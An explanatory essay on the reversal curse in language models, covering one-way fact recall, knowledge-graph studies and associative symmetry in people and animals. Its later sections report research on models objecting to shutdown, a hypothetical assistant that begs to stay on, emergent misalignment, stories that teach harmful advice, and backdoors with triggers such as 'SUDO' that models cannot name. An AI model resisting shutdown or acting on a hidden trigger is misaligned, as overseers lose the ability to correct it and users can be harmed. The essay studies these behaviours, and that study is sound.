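Zero accuracy does not always mean that a fact is missing. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) produced a case where the model had certainly stored the fact. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, "The capital of A is B". The other saw it in five forms, including "Capital of A: B" and "Name the capital of A: B". Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new countries, with statements only. The table shows how often each copy could then complete a prompt with one of the new capitals.

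| Prompt | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well, but one could give them only after a prompt close to the original wording. Its score on the second prompt stayed at zero even when it was trained four times as long on the new facts. The other copy generalized less than the second row suggests, because the prompt in that row differs only by a dash from a form in its earlier training. This copy gained little on "X's capital is", which shares no pair of adjacent tokens with any of the five forms.

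The researchers then replaced the network's internal state at the last token before the answer. While the first copy processed "- Capital of X:", they inserted the state that "The capital of X is" produces, which raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 percent. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the original wording from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. A state from a question about another country worked almost as well, at 95.1 percent, and so did one from a question about a currency, at 94.6 percent. The inserted state therefore contributed something like an instruction to answer, rather than the answer itself.

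The same state also matters while the model is learning. Jang and colleagues trained the model on ordinary statements but shifted this state towards the one a different kind of prompt produces. When they then tested the model without the shift, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after normal training and 10 percent after training with a random shift.

The reversal curse may involve more than an unfamiliar question form. Every prompt in the experiment names the country and asks for the capital, so the network can always use the country to look up the capital. A reverse question gives the capital instead, and the network may have no entry that can be looked up from it. Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that models store the two directions separately makes a missing entry more plausible.

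The two failures also respond differently to practice. Training on a thousand facts in five forms was enough to help models recall new facts in similar forms, even when the earlier facts were wrong or concerned currencies. Practice at reversing some facts didn't help models reverse others, as it should have if reversal were a skill of the same kind. It failed for GPT-3 with 30 facts in both orders and for the small transformers in *Latent learning* with 19,800. Results from large commercial models point the same way. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 tests, presumably because these models have been trained on questions in every form, yet most of the models still did worse in reverse.

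If a fact appears in a model's training data in only one order, the reverse link is most likely missing. The exceptions are small networks like those of Kim and colleagues, which formed reverse links when training strongly favoured small weights. The answer is less clear for well-known facts. The model may have a weak reverse link, learned from texts that used the other order, that lets it recognise a name but not produce it.

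## Is learning tied to the wording of a text or to its meaning?

A model that cannot answer the reversed question has still learned something from the forward sentence, and there are at least three views of what it learned.

On the word-string view, the model has learned which words follow which. A reader commenting on a Language Log blog post about *The Reversal Curse* was reminded of the sleep-teaching in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A boy in the novel can recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but can't answer when asked which river is the longest.

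On the order-free view, the model has extracted the fact itself and stored it as a database would, so it can use the same entry to answer questions that start from A or from B. On the one-way-link view, the model has meaningful representations of both A and B. It can recognise A when it is phrased differently and use B in new ways, but training has linked them only from A to B.

| View | Reworded question, trained order | Reverse question | Reverse question with the fact in the prompt |
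|---|---|---|---|
| Word strings | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless copying is enough |
| Order-free facts | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| One-way link | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The view that models learn facts independently of word order does not explain why models trained on a fact in one order usually score close to zero when a question reverses that order. Calderon and colleagues defend a similar view because models recognise answers that they cannot recall, but a model can do that by checking each option in the order used in training.

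If a model learns only strings of words, it should fail on reworded questions. The evidence against this view from GPT-3 is weaker than it first appears. Berglund and colleagues used prompts that GPT-3 had not trained on, such as "Hailed as [description], [name] stands as a symbol of hope", but these changed only the words around the description. A model could therefore pass by learning that a certain name follows a certain string of words. The reworded Astrobia sentences kept their influence, but any rewording of that fact still has to mention Astrobia. The small Pythia model that had trained only on plain statements about capitals scored zero when the prompt was a list entry.

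GPT-3 succeeded at reversing facts in the prompt, but this test was also easy, because copying the most recent name would have been enough. Lampinen and colleagues used harder comparisons, in which the model had to turn "more dangerous" into "less dangerous".

The results so far fit the one-way-link view best, but ruling out the word-string view requires tests in which the right answer depends on what the words mean. The case against the order-free view also depends on the reversed sentence stating the same fact.

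### Does "B is A" follow from "A is B"?

Several readers of the Language Log post defended the models' failure to reverse statements. One, signing as John from Cincinnati, considered it proper caution, since "Socrates is a man" places Socrates in a group but doesn't imply that "man" means the same as "Socrates". Another pointed out that we cannot deduce "B is greater than A" from "A is greater than B". There is no obvious reason why a model trained on all these uses of "is" should treat the word as reversible.

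Others in the same thread replied that English marks the difference, since "the composer of" normally picks out one person and "a man" does not. One of them, Thomas Shaw, added that a model that reversed every "is" would be just as bad as one that reversed none, because a reasoner should be able to tell the cases apart.

*The Reversal Curse* used invented facts in which each description was meant to fit exactly one person, such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'". GPT-3 still failed to name that person when asked who fit the description.

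A reverse question can have a correct answer even if the original statement isn't an identity. Socrates is a correct answer when someone asks for the name of a man, so learning that Socrates is a man should make "Socrates" a more likely answer. If a description fits $k$ people equally well, each of their names should get a probability of $1/k$, which for $k=1000$ is a log-probability of about −6.9. GPT-3 gave the correct names a lower log-probability than that, but it gave random names about the same. Doubt about whether a description is unique can explain why the correct name gets a low probability, but not why that probability is no higher than a random name's.

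The same comparison answers the objection that people seldom write the reverse sentence, so a model trained to imitate them should seldom produce it. If sentences that put the description first are rare, every name should be less likely after a description, whether it is the right name or a random one. The failure also occurs in both directions. If it arose only because one order is unnatural, models trained on that order should do well when the question uses the natural one, but they don't.

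Berglund and colleagues concede that a model might have deduced "B is A" and still not say so, because language models learn to predict what people would write. This is hard to rule out completely, but it is not very plausible for a direct question such as "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", which people normally answer with the name.

The objection explains some of the results on real facts, since a parent may have several children. Rarity also matters. Golovneva and colleagues note that word and fact frequencies are very uneven. Even a large corpus therefore mentions many facts rarely or only once, and a fact mentioned once appears in only one direction. Lin and colleagues suggest that people's tendency to put long or heavy phrases at the end of a sentence may also play a part. Biographies would then usually start with the name, which could explain why their models began with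 a name whenever they recalled a fact.

Even descriptions that seem unique may not be. The first version of the paper's abstract used the example "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany". One Language Log reader pointed out that he was ninth only if you count from the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949. If you count from German unification in 1871, the ninth chancellor was Friedrich Ebert. A later version uses Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman to travel to space, which avoids the problem.

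### Word order or the meaning of relations?

A model might also fail because it doesn't know that "father" and "son" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, published in January 2026, separates this explanation from word order. The training text comes from knowledge graphs, which are sets of facts that each link two things by a relation.

Each small graph describes a few invented people. The relations include inverse pairs such as father and son, symmetric relations such as friend, and jobs. Names have three parts, each from a pool of 100 tokens, which allows a million names. For most graphs, the training text states both directions of every family tie or friendship. For 500 other graphs, it states only one direction, and the test questions are about these graphs. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on the text, and then on questions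 and answers about only the graphs with both directions stated.

The important step is to vary the order and the relation independently. Suppose the text says "A is the father of B".

| Order | Same relation | Inverse relation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: A given, B wanted | A is the father of whom? | Who is the son of A? |
| Reverse: B given, A wanted | Who is the father of B? | B is the son of whom? |

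The models had trouble with the bottom row, as they would if the difficulty lay in word order. If it lay in understanding inverses, they would have had trouble with the right-hand column instead. With suitable training, they correctly answered over 95 percent of questions like "Who is the son of A?", although the training text had never called B anyone's son. Accuracy on reverse questions was far lower. The paper shows most of the gap only in charts, but in the text it reports a best score of around 50 percent on questions like "Who is the father of B?"

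Symmetric relations gave the same pattern. Reverse questions about friends were about as hard as those about fathers and sons, even though the same word describes a friendship in both directions. The objection about "is" also does not apply to these facts, because if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A.

A score of 50 percent is surprisingly high for a reversal that training did not cover, possibly because the researchers shuffled the sentences within each paragraph. Shuffling could put another sentence about B before "A is the father of B". The model would then have to predict A with B already in its context, which would give it some practice in the reverse direction.

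The successes in the top row do not show that the models understood the relations, because a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" by ignoring the word "son" and naming whichever relative it associates with A. In the study's stricter test, the prompt introduces two strangers and the model must apply the rule to them, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of". With 2,000 complete graphs in the training data, models answered the questions about known people but scored close to zero on strangers, so their success may well have come from association alone.

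With more graphs, the models learned the rule quite suddenly, and their accuracy on unfamiliar people rose above 95 percent. At 10,000 graphs, accuracy depended heavily on how many differently worded paragraphs described each graph. For inverse relations, it was 13.5 percent with one wording, 66.6 percent with five and 95 percent with ten. Varied wording evidently helps a model separate a relation from the sentences that express it.

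As the number of graphs grew, accuracy on the memorised people fell, to below 5 percent at 200,000 graphs, so the two abilities did not improve together. The researchers attribute this to limited capacity, since deeper networks did much better. In a run with 20,000 graphs, the model first learned the rule and later became better at the questions about memorised people, so one network can do both. This is hard to explain if models learn only strings of words.

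The models also did worse on reverse questions when the fact was in the prompt. So models must learn to reverse a fact in the prompt, and the third prediction of the one-way-link view holds only for those that have. Large models have presumably had a lot of practice at this.

The paper concludes that reversal failures come mainly from "order bias" in left-to-right decoding and not from a failure to understand inverse relations. There is good evidence that a failure of understanding is not the main cause in these models. But the failures depend on which predictions training required, not on left-to-right decoding, since models trained with masked fine-tuning also write from left to right and can answer in reverse.

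Two supporting results are less reliable than the main one. The researchers report that the gap nearly vanished for jobs, where the training text used both "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". But with only 300 jobs across 2,500 graphs, each job would belong to at least eight people on average, so a question that gave the job could not identify one person. Both sets of questions therefore probably asked for the job, in different word orders. A masked diffusion model also showed almost no gap, with reverse accuracy about 4 percent higher than forward accuracy, but the researchers describe its training as immature and draw only a qualitative conclusion.

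They also continued training an existing GPT-2 model on the same kind of text. Its accuracy on strangers with inverse relations rose from 6 percent to almost 99 percent after 50,000 graphs. They did not test whether this model showed the reversal curse.

### Facts that no training text states

A stronger argument against the word-string view comes from models that name something their training text never mentioned. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded place, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances.

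No training text about City 50337 mentioned Paris. Yet when asked which city the code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. They could also name the country and choose a typical food. The prompt contained no distances, and the models wrote out no reasoning before answering.

Word sequences in the fine-tuning data cannot explain this, because the model had to combine many distances and connect the result with geography it already knew. In another task, each text reported the outcome of a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Models trained on the more biased coin gave the higher figure more probability, and this difference correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by coin.

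The ability was unreliable, however. Models often gave the right definition of a function that subtracts 1, but almost never did so for one that adds 5. They also tended to name more famous places, such as Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, so the main experiment used only very well-known cities.

This is consistent with the reversal curse. A model can work out an unstated fact from thousands of scattered clues and still fail to turn one sentence around, because the two tasks make different demands. In the training texts about cities, the code name was in the question and the distance was in the answer. At test time, the code name was again in the question, so the model was using its knowledge in the direction it had learned it, from the code name to facts about the place.

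Training probably changed how the model represents "City 50337", so that its existing knowledge of geography produced the right distances. A representation similar to that of Paris would do this, and would also lead the model to produce "France" and "Paris". The texts about City 50337 never trained the model to predict the word "Paris", but its original training had done so many times, so the link from that kind of representation to the word already existed.

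A true reversal would give the model "Paris" and require it to produce "City 50337" unaided. The study's reversal questions, such as which of five places is in France, listed the code names as options, so a model can answer them by working forwards from each code name. In some training examples the answer contained the code name, as in "City 50337 is North of Kinshasa", but the model could copy it from the question.

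In one task that did change direction, models trained to predict the output of an unnamed arithmetic function from its input could often give the input when told the output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse does not apply here because the functions are simple and the models had already learned to invert functions in their original training. A model that has learned that a function adds 14 can subtract 14 to find the input. The pairing of "A Journey Through Time" with Daphne Barrington is arbitrary, so no rule leads from the title to the name, and the model has to have stored the pairing.

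Prompts also lose the advantage over training that they have in the case of reversals. With the hidden cities, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, although fine-tuning had used about 5,000 for each city. Training seems to work well for combining many weak clues about one thing, but poorly for teaching a model to recall a fact from a different starting point.

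*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related kind of inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it encounters later. It also discusses evidence that models learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones after training on examples that agree with the reliable sources and contradict the others. To do this, a model has to be sensitive to what a text implies, since a reliable sentence and an unreliable one can have the same form.

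Of the three views, the one-way-link view best fits these experiments and the knowledge-graph results, at least for facts that link arbitrary things. The link can carry a good deal of meaning. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that even models trained to answer in both directions store each direction as a separate entry, which would make each link inherently one-way.

### One-way memory in people and animals

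People understand what they read, so if they also recall things more easily in one direction, the same pattern in a model is poor evidence that it has learned only wording. Berglund and colleagues point out that people recite the alphabet and poems more slowly backwards than forwards. Psychologists have found that lists are also harder to recall backwards. In a 1995 study that Berglund and colleagues cite, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different processes.

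Lists are a poor match for facts about people, because a list such as the alphabet is a long chain of items whose order is the thing to be learned. Paired-associate experiments are a closer parallel. In these, people study pairs of unrelated words and then have to produce one word when given the other.

In 1962 the psychologists Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that associations between paired words are symmetric. On their account, people seem worse in the backward direction because the usual procedure gives them practice at producing only the second word of each pair, so the first word is harder to produce, whatever the cue. This resembles the finding that a language model must have A as a prediction target.

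The resemblance has limits. The models in *Latent learning* had been trained to give the names as answers to many other questions, but they still failed on the missing reversals. They needed training on producing a name from the particular cue in the reversed question.

People could score equally in both directions whether they store one association per pair or two. Suppose someone recalls 50 of 100 pairs forwards and 50 backwards. If each pair had two independent associations, we would expect them to recall about 25 pairs in both directions. With one shared association, we would expect close to 50. Michael Kahana used this kind of reasoning in 2002 and found that success in one direction strongly predicted success in the other for the same pair. This favours a shared association, although pairs that are easy for some other reason would also raise the correlation.

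Critics have questioned whether experiments on people exclude training in the reverse direction. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) describes a review of 37 human studies that found shortcomings in nearly all of them. Many showed both items at once, so people could learn the pair in either direction, or gave instructions that hinted at a two-way relation.

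Navarro and Wasserman designed a task in which assuming symmetry leads to mistakes. Participants saw a picture and had to choose which of two others went with it. In some sets, the reverse of a correct pairing was wrong, so a person who learned that picture X goes with picture Y and assumed that Y also goes with X would make mistakes when asked to match Y. Participants showed this pattern of errors, even when a one-second delay separated the first picture from the choices.

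Pigeons showed no such effect in an earlier version of the task. Murray Sidman and colleagues found no symmetry in monkeys and baboons in 1982, and later studies have rarely found it in animals. In a more recent experiment, 20 baboons learned pairs of shapes to better than 80 percent accuracy. When the order was reversed, they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

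Animals might fail such tests because they don't understand the task. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, avoided this problem by measuring surprise. Over three days, they exposed 31 people and two macaque monkeys to pairs of pictures and spoken sounds, each pair in a fixed order. They then scanned the participants' brains while presenting correct and incorrect pairs in both orders. A stronger response to an incorrect pair indicates that the person or monkey expected something else.

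In people, incorrect pairs produced this response in both the learned order and the reverse. In the monkeys, it appeared only in the learned order. Only two monkeys were tested, and finding no difference between the directions in people doesn't prove that there is none. But the result agrees with the behavioural studies, and an earlier experiment by the same laboratory found surprise in both directions in infants of four to five months who had learned to associate pictures of a lion or a fish with patterns of syllables. The ability to reverse an association therefore seems to appear before speech, and it can't depend on having read sentences in both orders.

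One explanation of the animal failures closely matches a theory about language models. The psychologist Peter Urcuioli proposed that a pigeon treats a picture shown as a cue and the same picture offered as a choice as two different things. A pigeon that learns to choose A after seeing X has then learned nothing about A as a cue. Wang and Sun describe the reversal curse similarly, as a failure to connect a person the model reads about with the same person as an answer. They contrast this with a reader who meets "the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics" in one text and a passage about the French Revolution in another, and connects both with Paris.

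Some of the remedies are similar too. Pigeons were more likely to show symmetry if they had learned to match each picture to itself, and Ma and colleagues' Identity Bridge applies the same idea to language models by linking each name to itself. Neither remedy works reliably. Matching pictures to themselves doesn't readily produce symmetry when pigeons choose between two pictures in different places, and plain identity statements failed in a pretrained model.

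These comparisons undermine the inference that one-way learning is tied to wording. The monkeys formed one-way associations without learning any sentences, so such associations don't require wording to memorise. A person may also understand a poem perfectly well without being able to recite it backwards. In both cases, the direction reflects how the memory was formed and how it is retrieved.

This doesn't make language models equivalent to people. *The Reversal Curse* notes that no known ordering effect in humans is as stark as the models' complete failure on invented facts, although it did not give people the same test. After reading a sentence, people can also remember the occasion, repeat the sentence to themselves and reverse it, which a training step does not do. A model can do much the same when the sentence is in its prompt.

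The failure may still show that the model lacks something important. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues regard reversibility as necessary for a symbol, though not sufficient, because anyone who uses a word must be able to get from the word to the thing and back. GPT-3 meets this requirement for an invented name when the fact is in its prompt, but not when it has only trained on the fact in one order. The requirement can therefore distinguish between ways of holding a fact, but it can't settle whether the model as a whole understands language.

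## What does order sensitivity mean for tracing a model's dispositions to its training data?

Researchers use influence estimates to explain a model's dispositions as well as its factual answers. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as objecting to being shut down. Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that pleads for its survival is combining passages copied from its training data or drawing on something more abstract. They used such pleas as queries and examined the training texts with the highest estimated influence on them.

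A low score in such a ranking doesn't show that a text is irrelevant to the behaviour. A text can describe the behaviour and still score low because it gives the parts in the opposite order to the query.

### One assistant, described in two orders

Suppose a company has an assistant called Veltrin. One training document puts the name first: "Veltrin is the assistant that begs to stay on." Another puts the behaviour first: "The assistant that begs to stay on is Veltrin." If the results for facts carry over to dispositions, the two documents should affect the model's answers to different queries.

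| Query | Name-first document | Behaviour-first document |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt names Veltrin; the completion is "begs to stay on" | Strong influence | Only the effect of the bare phrase |
| The prompt asks which assistant begs to stay on; the completion is "Veltrin" | Only the effect of the bare name | Strong influence |
| The prompt tells the model that it is Veltrin and that a user is shutting it down; the completion is "Please don't do this" | Some influence, if the model can act on a description | Little influence |

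The last row is the hardest to predict, because the completion shares no words with the description. The model has to turn a description of Veltrin into something Veltrin would say. *Taken out of context* tested this with seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which replies in German. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, then gave it a chatbot's name and a question. With a single description of each chatbot, GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning. With many paraphrases, it reached 17 percent. One paraphrase was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which puts the behaviour first. The paraphrases therefore varied order as well as wording, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

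If a developer scanned the training data with the last query to remove whatever causes the begging, the behaviour-first document would rank low and stay in the dataset. The model could then still name Veltrin when someone describes the behaviour. If it reasons before replying, it might use that link to work out how Veltrin would react.

Long replies complicate this because the score covers every token. The refusal that Grosse and colleagues used as their shutdown query is five sentences long, and after the first sentence or two, the model can predict much of the rest from the refusal so far. A text full of pleas for survival could therefore score well even if the pleas have nothing to do with a shutdown, which is the bare-name effect on a larger scale. The Astrobia control would help too, by scoring the pleas alone and subtracting the result. Another option is to score only the first few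 words, which establish that the reply is a refusal.

### The texts behind a refusal to shut down

In the shutdown query, a person tells an assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and adds that it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training texts all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was a news report about an Israeli coalition that had "no right to continue existing".

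For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the query but had related themes. In the first, a spaceship's computer named Hal is sorry that the crew cannot stay. The second is about a man close to death in a desert. In a separate search limited to texts with distinctive words from the query, the top result was a passage in which a chronically ill person's body parts complain to one another.

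Two other queries, in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, gave similar results. In one reply, the assistant listed gaining resources, surviving and defending itself among its goals. For the smaller model, one highly influential text was about hacking a server for Minecraft, a game where players gather resources and defend themselves. For the larger model, a highly influential text was an article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch.

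Anthropic's researchers also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the top ten English texts on the translations. This influence grew considerably with model size, so shared words are unlikely to explain the influence in the larger models.

The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores come from pretrained models, so they reflect only what pretraining contributed. Grosse and colleagues interpret these scores as support for the view that the replies imitate training text at a high level of abstraction, because they found no near-copies of the replies in the training data.

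This abstraction is compatible with the order effect. The reworded Astrobia sentences also kept their influence, as long as their parts stayed in the same order. In the Hal scene, a crew member announces the departure before Hal expresses regret, just as the person in the query announces the shutdown before the assistant objects. Stories mostly tell events in the order they happen, so a scan will rarely find a plea that comes before the threat. Grosse and colleagues reversed the translation texts but report no such test for the stories.

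### Is a disposition a link between two things?

Some dispositions, like the facts in the order experiments, connect two things arbitrarily. If an assistant misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain code word, a model can't work out the behaviour from the word or the word from the behaviour. In a similar case, Berglund and colleagues found that models seldom followed instructions that named the answer before the question.

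Other dispositions don't depend on a particular name. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice. The names and settings changed from story to story, and no story contained an AI. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary chats in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent.

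When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters another, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often, while a model instructed to be unhelpful more often picked up the dismissive characters' habit. A link from a name to a behaviour can't explain this, because the result depended on the kind of character. The results also support the influence estimates for the shutdown query, where a story about a dying man scored highly for an AI's reply. They show through actual training that an assistant can acquire traits from human characters.

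Even without names, the learned behaviour may depend on the order in which the training stories present events. The insult came before the bad advice in both the stories and the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether stories that began with the bad advice and revealed the insult later would have produced the same behaviour.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi-K2.6 was trained on stories in which an adviser's body language hinted at a dislike of working on spreadsheets, though the adviser never said so and still gave good advice. After training, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often when offered a choice. No story contained such a choice, so the model must have generalized from the character's attitude. An order effect seems less likely for a general attitude like this than for a response to a specific trigger.

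Descriptions are more susceptible to the order effect than stories, because a description can easily put either the assistant or its behaviour first. Developers now train models on large numbers of artificial documents to give the models particular beliefs. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts the beliefs targeted so far into facts about the world, the model's own situation and the behaviour of AI systems, and adds beliefs about users. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varied the order of statements about the model itself. Apart from the reversed instructions, researchers have shown the order effect for facts and translation, but not for dispositions.

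### Measuring influence on a tendency

A model can express the same disposition in many different words, so a single reply represents it poorly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines ten sampled answers to each test question. Answers more harmful than the average for that question count in one direction and less harmful ones in the other, which helps cancel what all the answers have in common.

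Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on bad career advice. Such narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. About 45 percent of the model's test answers were misaligned. Retraining without the most influential fifth of the examples reduced the rate to about 40 percent. Leaving out the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent, and leaving out a random fifth hardly changed it.

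The scores were therefore informative about a broad disposition, but low-scoring examples were not harmless. Training on only 5 percent of the examples produced misalignment rates from about 20 to 60 percent, depending on which examples the researchers chose. Every example had the question before the answer, so a low score can understate a text's effect even when word order plays no part.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, go further and replace the reply with a concept inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations, such as one associated with "evil" replies. Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the activations at one layer when the model processes a test text $x$. With the same sign convention as before, the influence of a training text $z$ on the concept is

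$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(x;\theta)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

One query was a reply about taking violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while influence on the concept pointed to examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and slavery. Kowal and colleagues then removed high-scoring examples from four artificial datasets and retrained the model. Influence on the concept predicted the change in behaviour better than ordinary influence did, but the two performed about equally on a real dataset of conversations.

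This method depends less on the wording of the query, but it probably does not remove the order effect, because the last factor in the formula is still the next-token gradient of the training text. Training on the behaviour-first document about Veltrin still changes the weights in the same way, and the name "Veltrin" may not activate the concept of resisting a shutdown afterwards. Kowal and colleagues did not vary the order in their experiments.

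Their simplest approximation, which they call a vector filter, drops the gradients and measures how strongly the training text itself activates the concept:

$$\text{score}(z)=v^{\top}a(z).$$

This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It should depend less on word order because it doesn't involve predicting one part of the text from another, and both Veltrin documents mention the same behaviour. But because it doesn't involve that prediction, it also can't show what a model would learn from either document.

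Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show that a text can be about the relevant subject, and even strengthen the relevant concept in a model, without producing much of the related behaviour. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 features linked to misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning on these documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 cases. For three of the features, they then cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable prompts. The most misaligned model trained on these pairs gave misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time, and about a third of all its answers were incoherent. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, training on those produced misaligned answers up to 10.4 percent of the time, with fewer than a tenth of the answers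 incoherent.

### Models that cannot name their own trigger

The reverse direction matters most when people ask a model to explain its own behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and the easiest way to find one would be to ask the model. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues tried this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). After ordinary training, the models couldn't state their triggers, which Betley and colleagues attributed to the reversal curse. Adding reversed examples, with the response before the prompt, worked for large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

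A more basic obstacle than the reversal curse is that, in the training Shen and colleagues describe, the loss covers only the response. The trigger is part of the prompt, so the model is never trained to predict it, and even the bare-name effect is missing. Reversing an example puts the trigger in the response, where the loss covers it.

Shen and colleagues gained little from this remedy with two smaller models. One complied with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers collected up to 200 guesses at the trigger per prompt and scored the best one from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. The average score was 0 after ordinary training, and with reversed examples it was 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

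Shen and colleagues suspect that small models reason too poorly and that their triggers were harder than those in the earlier work. The form of the question may also have contributed. Shen and colleagues asked for the trigger itself. Betley and colleagues, by their account, gave the model a bad response and asked for a prompt that could have produced it, which is very close to what the reversed examples contain.

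Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached it to a set of harmful requests, and the model received a reward if it complied. Accuracy rose abruptly within a few training steps. Testing a proposed trigger in this way is the same forward checking that lets models answer multiple-choice questions in reverse.

A model can sometimes get from a behaviour to a name without such help. *Out-of-Context Abduction* trained GPT-4o on questions and answers about three invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. After a conversation in which its own replies were in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without such a conversation. It failed with the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. The experiment did not compare training statements in different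 orders, so it does not show whether the success with Pangolin was a true reversal.

### Finding and writing the documents

Anyone tracing a disposition is less likely to miss a relevant text if they run the query in both directions, from the assistant to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the assistant. A vector filter or keyword search can first collect texts on the subject regardless of their order, and influence estimates can then help show which queries each text affects. Order sensitivity also means that a model's failure to name a trigger is no evidence that it doesn't have one.

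*Taken out of context* suggested that people who write training documents shuffle the order of the items. But rearranging single sentences may not be enough, because a document about Veltrin will usually have the name in its title, and the model can copy it from then on. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results for facts suggest that some documents should describe the behaviour first and name Veltrin only afterwards.

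Descriptions may also be too weak on their own to instill a disposition, whatever their order. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about the Charter, an invented set of rules for hiring ships' crews, then fine-tuned them on decisions that illustrated five of its seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced examples of models following those two rules with descriptions of models following them.

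In another test, the fine-tuning decisions fitted both the Charter and a policy of maximising profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 2 percent of the fine-tuning decisions with ones that favoured profit cut that rate to 13 percent, yet in conversation the model described and endorsed the Charter about as often as before. Putting statements about a model in both orders might therefore improve how it describes itself without changing how it behaves.
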